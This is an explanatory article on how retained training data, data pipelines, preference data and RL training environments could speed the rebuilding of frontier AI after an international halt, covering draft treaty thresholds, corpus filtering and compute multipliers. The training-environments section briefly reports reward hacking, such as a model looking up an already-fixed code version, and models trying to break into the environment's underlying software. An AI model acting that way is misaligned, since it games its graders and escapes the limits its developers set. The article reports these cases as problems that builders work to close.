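# Retained training data and data pipelines as a means of rebuilding frontier AI

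## Halting AI development and the question of what is kept

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models on very large amounts of text and other data, using specialised computer chips. Some researchers, and some people inside the companies, want a halt, meaning an international agreement among states to stop or cap the training of more capable models. A halt would leave the existing training datasets on disk, along with the software that prepared them, and a state that left or broke the agreement could use them to build frontier models again. No agreement in force limits training datasets.

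A halt is still only a proposal. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, but Wu reported that the meeting produced no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi later agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither agreement covers model training. Some of the pressure to go further comes from AI companies. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved monitoring, or alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend), well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*,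 2026).

### How a frontier model is made

Most frontier models are neural networks that take in a passage of text and predict how it continues. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to store what the model learns. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the accompanying code and enough chips can run the model without the training data.

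Training begins with pretraining. Developers assemble a pretraining corpus, mostly text and computer code, and split it into tokens, the units a language model reads. A token is about four characters of English, and a frontier model's corpus contains trillions of them. The model reads a passage from the corpus and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The model gradually learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these improve its predictions. Raw web pages make poor training material, so developers first run them through a data pipeline, which consists of the code, classifiers and settings that remove duplicates and junk and determine how much of each kind of text goes into the corpus.

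A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training makes the model more useful as an assistant. Developers train it on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, and then on preference data, which records which of two or more answers a judge preferred. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times in a training environment and the training program strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. A training environment is a simulated task setting with an automatic grader, such as a broken program and a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. The order and mixture of these stages vary from company to company, and each stage leaves its own files.

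Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total does not depend on what the tokens contain, so training on 10 trillion tokens of spam takes as much computation as training on 10 trillion tokens of textbooks, but produces a far worse model.

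### What a halt would look like

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at all mental tasks) as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would hold back AI development until it can proceed safely, which the researchers think could take decades. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

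The core of the draft is a set of numbers:

| Limit | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on larger training runs |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Ban on larger post-training runs, including further training of models older than the agreement |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
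| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Entry in a register and a place in a declared, monitored facility |

An H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this cluster size to fit the training thresholds. Running at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, the sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A group with a hidden cluster of this size could therefore pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Ten thousand H100s at the same rate would reach the ban in about 28 hours, though Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size.

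The ban covers training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10^24 by then. People could keep using those models, as the draft is meant to preserve current applications while stopping further advances.

A cap on computing does not achieve that by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. After two more years at that pace, a training run at the permitted 10^24 FLOP would match one of 9 × 10^24 today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient chips and ways of spreading a training run over scattered sites. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*,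 reaches the same conclusion about a similar cap, but names the quality of training data alongside algorithms as a reason models would keep improving.

In the draft, data is mostly something to inspect. A party that wants to train above the Monitored Threshold must report all its training data beforehand and give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to it. The definition of frontier methods also mentions data curation. But no article orders anyone to destroy datasets or weights, so a developer that complied in full could keep both.

 

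Other proposals have the same emphasis. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that a halt might need, from tracking chip shipments to monitoring key researchers and protecting whistleblowers. It has entries for securing model weights and protecting algorithmic secrets, but none for training datasets. One reason for this emphasis is that chips are scarce, expensive physical objects from a handful of factories, while a file costs almost nothing to copy. Another is the belief that chips matter most. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition between the United States and China, calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI.

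Halts can also begin at very different levels of AI capability. *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, has the United States and China delay superintelligence to 2040. According to the summary in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. A pause at that level would leave developers with the data used to build much stronger models than a halt at the level of 2025 would.

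### Reconstitution and breakout time

Reconstitution means rebuilding a capability that a party gave up or destroyed, in this case a frontier model. Any plan for a halt has to account for it because states can leave. The draft treaty lets a state withdraw at twelve months' notice, during which it must surrender or disable its chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The only example given of these other assets is chip-making equipment, and it is unclear whether a dataset would count.

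Breakout time is the time a party would need to go from what an agreement permits to a prohibited capability. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep that country about a year away from having enough material for one bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. For AI, Scher and colleagues consider that if states dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They don't propose this, because they expect monitoring to work and want people to keep the benefits of existing models. Their draft therefore accepts a shorter breakout time.

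A proposal written in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, bases the whole agreement on breakout time, the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to reach dangerous capability. It would set the permitted level of AI so that breakout time is still two to three years. Dangerous capability means AI that can improve itself without human help or that enables attacks with biological weapons. The margin is wide because estimates of breakout time are poor. If governments aimed for three years and got one, they would still have time to act, but if they aimed for one year, they might have only four months. Progress also speeds up because existing models help researchers build the next ones, so the last fifth of the distance to dangerous capability takes less time than the fifth before it.

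Negotiators could reach the target by cutting the number of chips that any one party may hold, or by destroying the weights of the strongest models to lower the starting point. The author thought at the time that self-improving AI was only one to two years away, so freezing everything in place would already have missed the target. The author therefore proposed destroying at least the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's most capable models. Destroying weights could set developers back only as far as the best models whose weights anyone can download, which the author put six to eight months behind the leaders.

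The proposal barely addresses stored data, which leaves a gap in its reasoning. Suppose a company deletes the weights of its best model under supervision but keeps the corpus, the preference data, the training environments and the pipeline. It would still have most of the inputs for a second attempt. If those files save a lot of time, breakout time is shorter than an estimate based only on chips and surviving weights would suggest.

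Breakout time also does not stay fixed after negotiators agree on it. In Gan's model of a pause, a country six months behind the leader initially needs twelve months to catch up. Computing capacity doubles every six months, and after two years the same country needs only 5.74 months. The scenario is illustrative, and a limit on chip production, which the draft treaty allows, would slow the decline. Gan derives the effect from computing, existing capability and the spread of knowledge between countries, with no separate term for data.

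### Data as a latent asset

Anyone with the chips to run a model's weights can use them immediately. A retained dataset does nothing by itself, but it shortens a later rebuild. Its value to a party that breaks out of a halt is the amount of time it saves in rebuilding.

That difference can be zero, because a party may be able to download the same material again or may have other work that takes longer. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A state that had to build one could collect new data during that time. Under the draft treaty, however, the chips remain in monitored buildings. A government that expelled the inspectors would already have its computing, so the months needed to collect, clean and test new data could delay it more than the training run.

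How much risk stored data poses depends on what else remains after a halt and on how hard the data is to replace. Would a party that gave up its weights but kept its data be almost as close to a frontier model as one that kept both? If so, could states limit data at all, given that much of it is public and the rest fits on disks that are easy to copy and hide?

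## Pretraining corpora, the pipelines that make them, and what they add

By volume, nearly all the data used to train a frontier model is pretraining text. Developers hold a raw crawl, a curated corpus, and the data pipeline that turns the crawl into the corpus. The raw crawl is a copy of web pages as the servers delivered them, including menus, advertisements and formatting code. The curated corpus is the much smaller body of clean text that the model reads. A developer that lost the corpus but kept the crawl and the pipeline could rebuild the corpus by running the pipeline again. A developer that kept only the corpus could retrain a model immediately, but could not easily add newer pages or change the selection.

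Frontier companies publish very little about their pipelines. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released its Olmo 3 models together with their data, code and training logs, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each step. The larger model has 32 billion weights and was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. This took roughly 10^24 FLOP, the size at which the draft treaty would begin to ban training runs.

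### From web pages to a corpus

The pipeline starts with 104 snapshots of the web, taken from 2013 to the end of 2024 by Common Crawl, an organisation that gives them away. Text extraction, which removes the formatting code from each page, left 252.6 billion documents.

Heuristic filters, which are simple rules about what a document looks like, come next and account for most of the documents removed. Rules on length removed about 40% of the documents, and rules on symbols removed another 22%. Other rules removed spam sites and pages with repeated text. A small language-identification classifier then removed documents that were not in English. These steps left 38.7 billion documents.

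Much of what remained was duplicate text, because Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly. Ettinger and colleagues removed it in three passes. The first computed a short fingerprint of each document's text and kept one document per fingerprint, which eliminated two thirds of the pool.

The second pass looks for near-copies, such as a news story that appears on several sites under different headers. The software breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity s of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long, so the software uses a method called MinHash to give each document 26 codes of 11 numbers each. Any one number matches between two documents with probability s, so a whole code matches with probability s^11, and at least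 one of the 26 codes matches with probability 1 − (1 − s^11)^26. That probability is 90% for a similarity of 0.8 and about 1% for a similarity of 0.5. The software then checks the matches directly and keeps the most recent copy.

The third pass removes passages, such as cookie notices, that are repeated across otherwise different documents. It searches for any stretch of 500 bytes or more that occurs more than once. This pass removed few whole documents but 14% of the text.

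| Step in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 |
| Heuristic filters and language identification | 38.7 |
| Exact deduplication | 12.8 |
| Near-copy deduplication | 9.8 |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |

The surviving documents contain 36.5 trillion bytes of text, or about 8.1 trillion tokens.

Reflection, an AI company that released an open-weight model called Beam in November 2026, counted tokens instead of documents at each step. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company began with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and outside suppliers. After exact deduplication, the English and technical pages held 111.0 trillion tokens. Near-copy deduplication cut this to 52.7 trillion, heuristic filters to 19.5 trillion and quality classifiers to 9.7 trillion, about 9% of the 111.0 trillion.

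Reflection also changed the order of the work, sorting pages on mathematics, programming and science into separate streams before filtering, because the standard filters would have thrown out 80–88% of the technical web text it ended up using. That text came to 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the unique tokens in Beam's corpus. Rules that count symbols probably misclassify formulas and program code as junk. A developer that followed the published recipe would have lost this material without noticing.

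Quality classification ranks the documents that pass the rule-based filters. Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell good documents from bad ones. Their good examples were mostly explanations and chatbot conversations, and their bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text, so "quality" here roughly means resemblance to a helpful answer. A second classifier sorted documents into 24 topics. They divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, which gave 480 buckets.

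Mixing determines how much of each bucket the model is trained on. To choose the mix of topics, Ettinger and colleagues trained a swarm of very small models, each with 30 million weights and 3 billion tokens, on different random mixtures. For each test, they fitted an equation that predicts a model's performance from its mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average across the tests. A swarm needs about five models per topic, or around 120 for 24 topics. By the usual formula, training all 120 takes about 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring would start under the draft treaty. The treaty's separate restrictions on research might still cover such experiments.

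The resulting mixture contained far more text on science and software than the web does. Models with a billion weights performed better on average when trained on it, though their scores fell slightly on 13 of 54 tests.

Within each topic, the pipeline repeats the best documents and drops the worst. Let x be a document's position in the quality ranking, from 0 to 1. The number of times the model reads it is

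f(x) = C(x − a)^p · e^(λ(x − a)) for x ≥ a, and 0 below a.

Ettinger and colleagues set a to 0.4, which discards the bottom 40%. They then solved for C, p and λ under two conditions. First, the area under the curve must equal the number of tokens wanted from the topic divided by the number available. If a topic has 100 billion tokens and the mixture needs 200 billion, the area must be 2. Second, the model must read the best tier no more than seven times on average.

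In trials with billion-weight models, Ettinger and colleagues compared the curve with the simpler method of keeping the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the same documents and repeating them equally. They measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. On programming tests the curve did considerably better, scoring 0.719 against 0.880 for the best of the simpler selections.

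The final corpus contained 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76% of it and academic PDFs 14%, with most of the rest coming from program code and mathematical web pages. The PDFs needed their own pipeline, in which a model converted page images into text. The institute crawled 238 million PDFs and kept 108 million. Later training stages added a smaller amount of more specialised text, much of it generated by models.

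Filtering at this scale is cheap compared with training. The heuristic filters, language identification and quality scoring took 1,030 hours on large rented servers and cost about $11,300. Training the 32-billion-weight model took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The filtering cost is about 0.4% of that, but it excludes deduplication, PDF processing, all the experiments and staff.

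Processing web text can still be slow for a team with little hardware. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus of 41 billion tokens, about half a percent the size of Olmo 3's web pool. Extracting the text took three weeks on one dedicated server, and filtering and deduplication took another week and a half on seven nodes of a supercomputer. A state able to break out of a halt would presumably have more servers, and the extraction is easy to split among them.

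### What is bulky and what is small

A token of English takes up about four bytes as plain text. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

15 × 10^12 tokens × 4 bytes = 6 × 10^13 bytes = 60 terabytes.

At four bytes per token, the corpus would fit on three 20-terabyte hard drives. Four bytes is probably slightly low, since the Olmo 3 figures of 36.5 trillion bytes and 8.1 trillion tokens give 4.5. At that rate the corpus would take 68 terabytes before compression, or four drives, which would still fit in a backpack.

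Raw crawls are far larger than the finished text. If an average page takes 100 kilobytes with its formatting code, Reflection's 245 billion pages come to about 25 petabytes, some 400 times as much. Storing that takes a room full of equipment, which a developer could not easily carry away or hide. The raw crawl is also the part of the data that has had the least work put into it.

Most of the work of building a corpus is recorded in files that are tiny compared with the corpus itself. The quality curves for all the web text in Olmo 3 are defined by 72 fitted numbers, three for each of 24 topics. The mixing ratios fit on a page, and the small classifiers and filtering code would fit on a memory stick. Ettinger and colleagues gave each document a 16-byte fingerprint, so a complete list of the 3.15 billion web documents in their mixture would take about 50 gigabytes, which a phone can hold. Someone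 with that list, the raw crawl and the same extraction software could find the chosen documents again without any classifier.

Records of experiments are also small, and the negative results save the most time. Ettinger and colleagues tested a published set of rules for spotting bad sentences and found that only two of them improved the data. For a later training stage, they considered 25 sources of mathematical text and chose five after running 80 trials. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a smaller pipeline, compares four versions of a web filter. The final version adds several rules for cleaning individual lines but drops the offensive-word filter used in two earlier versions. A team without these records would have to run the trials again to learn which filters to leave out.

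A halt agreement that required developers to delete large text collections but overlooked the small files of code and notes would therefore leave them with most of what they had learned about data.

### Measuring what better data saves

Researchers usually express the value of better data or methods as a compute multiplier, also known as a compute-equivalent gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) defines it so that an innovation that halves the computing needed for a given performance has a gain of 2. A party with a fixed number of chips could use a multiplier of 2 to train an equally capable model in half the time, or a better model in the same time.

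Reflection used the measure to judge every change to Beam's data. It first trained a series of models of increasing size on a baseline recipe and fitted a curve to the results,

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the loss (the model's average prediction error), C is the computing used and b is negative, so that loss falls towards c as computing grows. It then made one change to the data and trained the series again. If a changed model reached loss L with computing C, its multiplier was

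CE = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b).

The expression after 1/C is the amount of compute the baseline recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. Reflection ignored changes of less than 5%, because the random start of training alone can produce differences that large.

Reflection's largest reported gain of this sort came from a better quality classifier. Two popular public classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52 on a set of hard cases that Reflection had picked by hand, where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that Reflection trained on a strong language model's grades of several hundred thousand documents scored 0.91. Using it to rank the English web text gave a multiplier of 1.35 relative to the better public classifier. Repeating good documents more often, as Olmo 3 did, saved roughly another 10%.

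These numbers are modest given how much work each change took, but developers make many such changes over the years, and the total may be large.

### The crossed experiment of 2026

An experiment from September 2026 was designed to measure that total separately from the gains due to better models. It used one published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the network's design and training settings, and the recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The corpora begin with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, whose documents come from crawls of the whole web and were selected using a classifier trained to predict what will improve a model.

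The experimenters then crossed the two series, training models with the 2019 recipe on 2025 data and with the 2025 recipe on 2019 data. They used compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and the same tokenizer throughout. At each budget they varied the number of weights and the number of training tokens to find the best balance between them. They scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. They could not compare the models by loss, because a model tends to have a lower loss on text that resembles its training data.

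At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the oldest to the newest corpus gave a multiplier of 12.0, and moving from the oldest to the newest recipe gave 3.7. Because these gains multiply, they can fairly be compared by their logarithms, and on that scale data accounts for about two thirds of the improvement.

The experimenters also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at a budget of 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They gave each recipe and each corpus a fixed number of points and predicted every score by adding the two. This explained 88% of the variance in the scores, leaving 12% for interactions and noise. A good corpus therefore helps an old recipe about as much as a new one. A party that had kept its data but lost its training code could use a published recipe and still get most of the benefit of its data.

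The two multipliers overlap, though. If they were independent, the 2025 recipe and corpus together would have a multiplier of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured joint gain was a factor of 1.57 per year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. Score gains can add up fairly well at one compute budget even when the compute savings don't multiply across budgets.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to frontier models, because the runs were so small. A budget of 10^19 FLOP trains a model with around 300 million weights on 6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 took about 300,000 times as much compute. The paper notes that many improvements in model design prevent failures that small runs never encounter. The experiment therefore undervalues model improvements. It also used only one training run for each of the 49 combinations.

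The choice of tests also affects how corpora rank. The Pile, a corpus of 22 sources that include medical papers, patents and program code, did much worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText, but it is unlikely to be the poorer resource in general. OLMES questions are written in ordinary English prose, and training on patents does little to help a model answer them. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

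There is also some reason to expect careful selection to help large models less. Junk in the corpus takes up capacity that a small model needs for useful text, while a large model can absorb mediocre text and still learn from it. A large model is also trained on so many tokens that a very selective corpus would have to be repeated many times. When Reflection tested how much of its English web text to keep, the smallest models did best with the top 15% and the largest test models with the top 30%. It kept 45% for Beam itself, which was larger still.

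However, the experiment leaves out much of what companies pay for. Most of its corpora are different selections from Common Crawl. None contain text written by models, work by hired experts or private sources, so the experiment cannot show how much those add.

### Data or algorithms

Estimates of AI progress usually group data and algorithms together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls the combination "software progress" in a February 2026 guide. The guide estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Published estimates vary even more, with error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

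A tenfold saving each year is hard to reconcile with how little the models' designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, which would imply a millionfold saving, yet their designs are recognisably alike. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that most of the gain came from data. Another is that a few changes in algorithms bring larger savings as training runs grow.

The guide takes its main argument for data from an August 2025 essay that compares Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two have almost the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 is far better. The essay attributes this mainly to a corpus that is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. It offers no measurements, and a larger corpus also means more computing, so the example does not isolate the effect of data quality. To isolate it, the essay proposed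 training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same computing. The crossed experiment did this a year later and found that data mattered more than the recipe, as the essay had predicted.

The case for algorithms rests on a 2025 paper by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that the computing needed for a given performance had fallen by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They first removed the improvements in a small modern model one at a time, and found that most had a multiplier below 2. All the improvements they tested, including the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer that nearly all language models now use, had a combined multiplier of only 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so here too the improvements overlapped.

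Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Their curves, extended to the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP typical of notable models in 2023, give a multiplier of 352 for an early transformer over an LSTM. A better rule for dividing compute between weights and tokens adds a factor of 3.7. Together the two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that they can account for. A further factor of 6.5 is unexplained, and better data is one of several possible causes.

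The second of these changes also concerns data. Under the old rule, developers used most extra computing to add weights. Under the new one, known as Chinchilla scaling, they increase weights and tokens in equal proportion, which requires a large enough corpus.

The study extrapolates from models with at most 29 million weights. Epoch AI objects that experiments below 10^18 FLOP cannot settle what happens at 10^23, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their totals are sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve. The first version of the paper put the total for the same years at 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The share due to the two large changes differs much less between versions. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, gave it as 91% in a summary of the first version, for runs of 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

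Gundlach and colleagues estimate data's multiplier at 3 or less, based on the literature rather than experiments of their own. They call the figure highly uncertain and leave it out of their total. It comes mainly from an earlier comparison of public web corpora, in which most of the older corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another in runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The makers of the newest corpus in that comparison put its advantage at a factor of 10. In the revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues say that more recent corpora, including UltraFineWeb, could have a larger effect.

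So the two studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. They cover different years, and the crossed experiment's series begins in 2019, after the LSTM had gone out of use. Gundlach and colleagues measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, which captures little of the benefit of a corpus rich in explanations and solved problems. The crossed experiment measures how well a model answers questions, where such a corpus helps directly. Developers care more about question answering, so the crossed experiment's result is more relevant to rebuilding a useful model, at least if it holds at scale.

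All of these researchers accept that better data saves computing and that results from small models are a weak guide to large ones. They disagree about how much of the total saving at the frontier comes from data, and nobody has published a crossed experiment near that scale. Epoch AI's guide gives important roles to both better data and algorithms that need scale, but concedes that the numbers may not add up with either explanation. It also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training runs, which better data explains more easily than such algorithms do.

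The answer affects how well a halt that caps computing would work. If most gains come from algorithms that help only in large runs, a cap would also slow the improvement of methods, as Gundlach and colleagues expect. Gains from data may not depend on scale in the same way. Reflection and the Allen Institute chose their filters and mixtures largely with small models, which a developer could still do under a cap.

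### What a private corpus adds to a public one

The multiplier of 12 compares two public corpora, so it does not measure the value of a retained corpus. A state that had destroyed all its own data would start again with the best corpus it could download, not OpenWebText. The value of retaining a company's private corpus therefore depends on its multiplier over the best public one.

Beam gives a rough idea of how much a private classifier helps. The multiplier of 1.35 compares a private classifier with a public one on the same web pages. The further 10% should not be counted, because the Allen Institute has published the method. Reflection pretrained Beam in just under four weeks. If the classifier's advantage applied to the whole corpus, pretraining without it would have taken nine or ten days longer. That assumption is generous, because English web pages made up only 35% of the pretraining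 data.

That figure covers one component at one fairly new company. It leaves out the pages Reflection obtained from outside suppliers and its own text-extraction software, which preserves formulas and code that public tools often damage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have worked on their corpora for much longer, and their advantage over public data could be several times larger, though they have not published a measurement. If a private corpus had a multiplier of 3 over the public one, a two-month training run would take six months without it, and the four extra months would be a substantial part of the breakout time that negotiators are trying to secure.

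## Preference data, expert work and training environments

Developers need further data to turn a pretrained model into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks with software. This data is far smaller than the pretraining corpus and mostly made to order. After post-training, a company holds preference data, demonstrations and training environments.

These files can account for much of a model's ability. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came from post-training alone. Some of those gains came from more computing, but reinforcement learning can use extra computing only if the model has enough good tasks to practise on.

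### Preference data

Picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one. A labeller reads a prompt and two answers, then marks a preference on a scale of, say, five or eight points. Developers usually reduce this to a record of which answer the labeller preferred.

They use the records to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number, the score r, for each answer. The usual method, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, assumes that the difference between two scores determines how likely a judge is to prefer one answer. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

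P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the prompt is a child's question about why the sky is blue. Answer A is simple, answer B is correct but full of jargon, and the labeller prefers A. An untrained reward model might score A at 1.2 and B at 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 62%. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice, here −ln 0.622 = 0.47. Training then adjusts the weights to widen the gap. With scores of 1.9 and 0.4, the probability rises to 82% and the loss falls to 0.20. If the labeller had chosen B, the initial loss would have been 0.97, and training would have pushed the scores the other way.

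The reward model can then replace the labeller. The model in training writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, omits the reward model and trains directly on the stored pairs. It uses the same formula but scores an answer as β ln(p/p₀), where p is the answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant.

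Preference data takes up very little space. Lambert describes a typical small contract of about $500,000, with the data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. At his price of $1 to $10 per label, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. If a prompt and two answers come to 1,500 tokens, 500,000 comparisons take up about 3 gigabytes.

### Demonstrations

Developers use demonstrations, such as a lawyer's analysis of a contract, for supervised fine-tuning. This works almost exactly like pretraining, except that the training program counts only errors in the answer, so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. The adjustments to the model are also smaller. In OLMo 2, the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 30 times lower in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

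In the early days of chatbots, people wrote most demonstrations. According to Lambert, strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Developers therefore spend much of their human-labor budget on prompts and on tasks near the limit of what models can do. Many of those tasks go into training environments.

### Training environments

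For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and start-ups that build training environments, and published the results in January 2026. They define an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. It might be a copy of a travel website, a spreadsheet program or a code repository. A task adds a prompt and a grader to the environment. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

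A training environment can be built around a replica of a workplace chat tool. The prompt is an instruction to find a customer's report of a fault, open a ticket, assign it to the engineer on call and post the ticket number in the support channel. The model's tools are functions for searching messages, creating tickets and posting. When the model stops, the grader checks the replica's database against four criteria, one for each step.

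The grader then turns the checks into a reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which describes further training of an open Nvidia model, gives a concrete rule. The reward is normally the share c of criteria met, less a deduction for forbidden content. If the model causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward is 0.25c − 0.25. If it tries to break into the software behind the environment, the reward is −0.25. Four attempts at the chat task might score as follows:

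| Attempt | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four criteria | 1.00 | +0.69 |
| Meets two criteria | 0.50 | +0.19 |
| Meets all four but deletes a channel | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| Tries to reach the underlying software | −0.25 | −0.56 |

The training program makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Under this rule, a careful half-finished attempt is worth more than a complete one that does damage.

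When every attempt at a task earns the same reward, the model learns nothing because there are no differences in reward to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time. Their main worry was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task. In a code repository, for example, it may look up the later version that contains the fix. Builders usually need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes.

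Software can produce some environments automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, and no other test broke. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. If each task took up a gigabyte, DeepSeek's set would fit on two 20-terabyte drives.

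A single environment can have a measurable effect. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports that training in one simulated server of software tools raised a model's score on a public tool-use test from 48 to 56. The test measures much the same skill that the environment trains, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model does other work.

### Prices and suppliers

Published prices come mostly from interviews and trade reports, and they vary with difficulty. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the data trade, also gives price quotes for records of people using applications, which can serve as demonstrations.

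| Item | Approximate price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference label | $1 to over $10 | Lambert |
| Record of a user's actions in an application | $150–$440 | 虎嗅网 |
| Record of a complete piece of office work | $1,500 | 虎嗅网 |
| Task with grader | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Simple website replica | $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful replica of a workplace chat tool | $300,000 | Barber and Denain |

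Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared access. Buyers who pay for exclusivity must expect an advantage from keeping the environment away from competitors, since exclusivity does not improve the environment itself.

AI companies pay these prices partly because a bad task wastes computing power. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $480 of computing per task in each training run, or $2,400 if the company uses the task in five runs. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so they have an interest in high prices, but the interviews show that buyers pay for quality.

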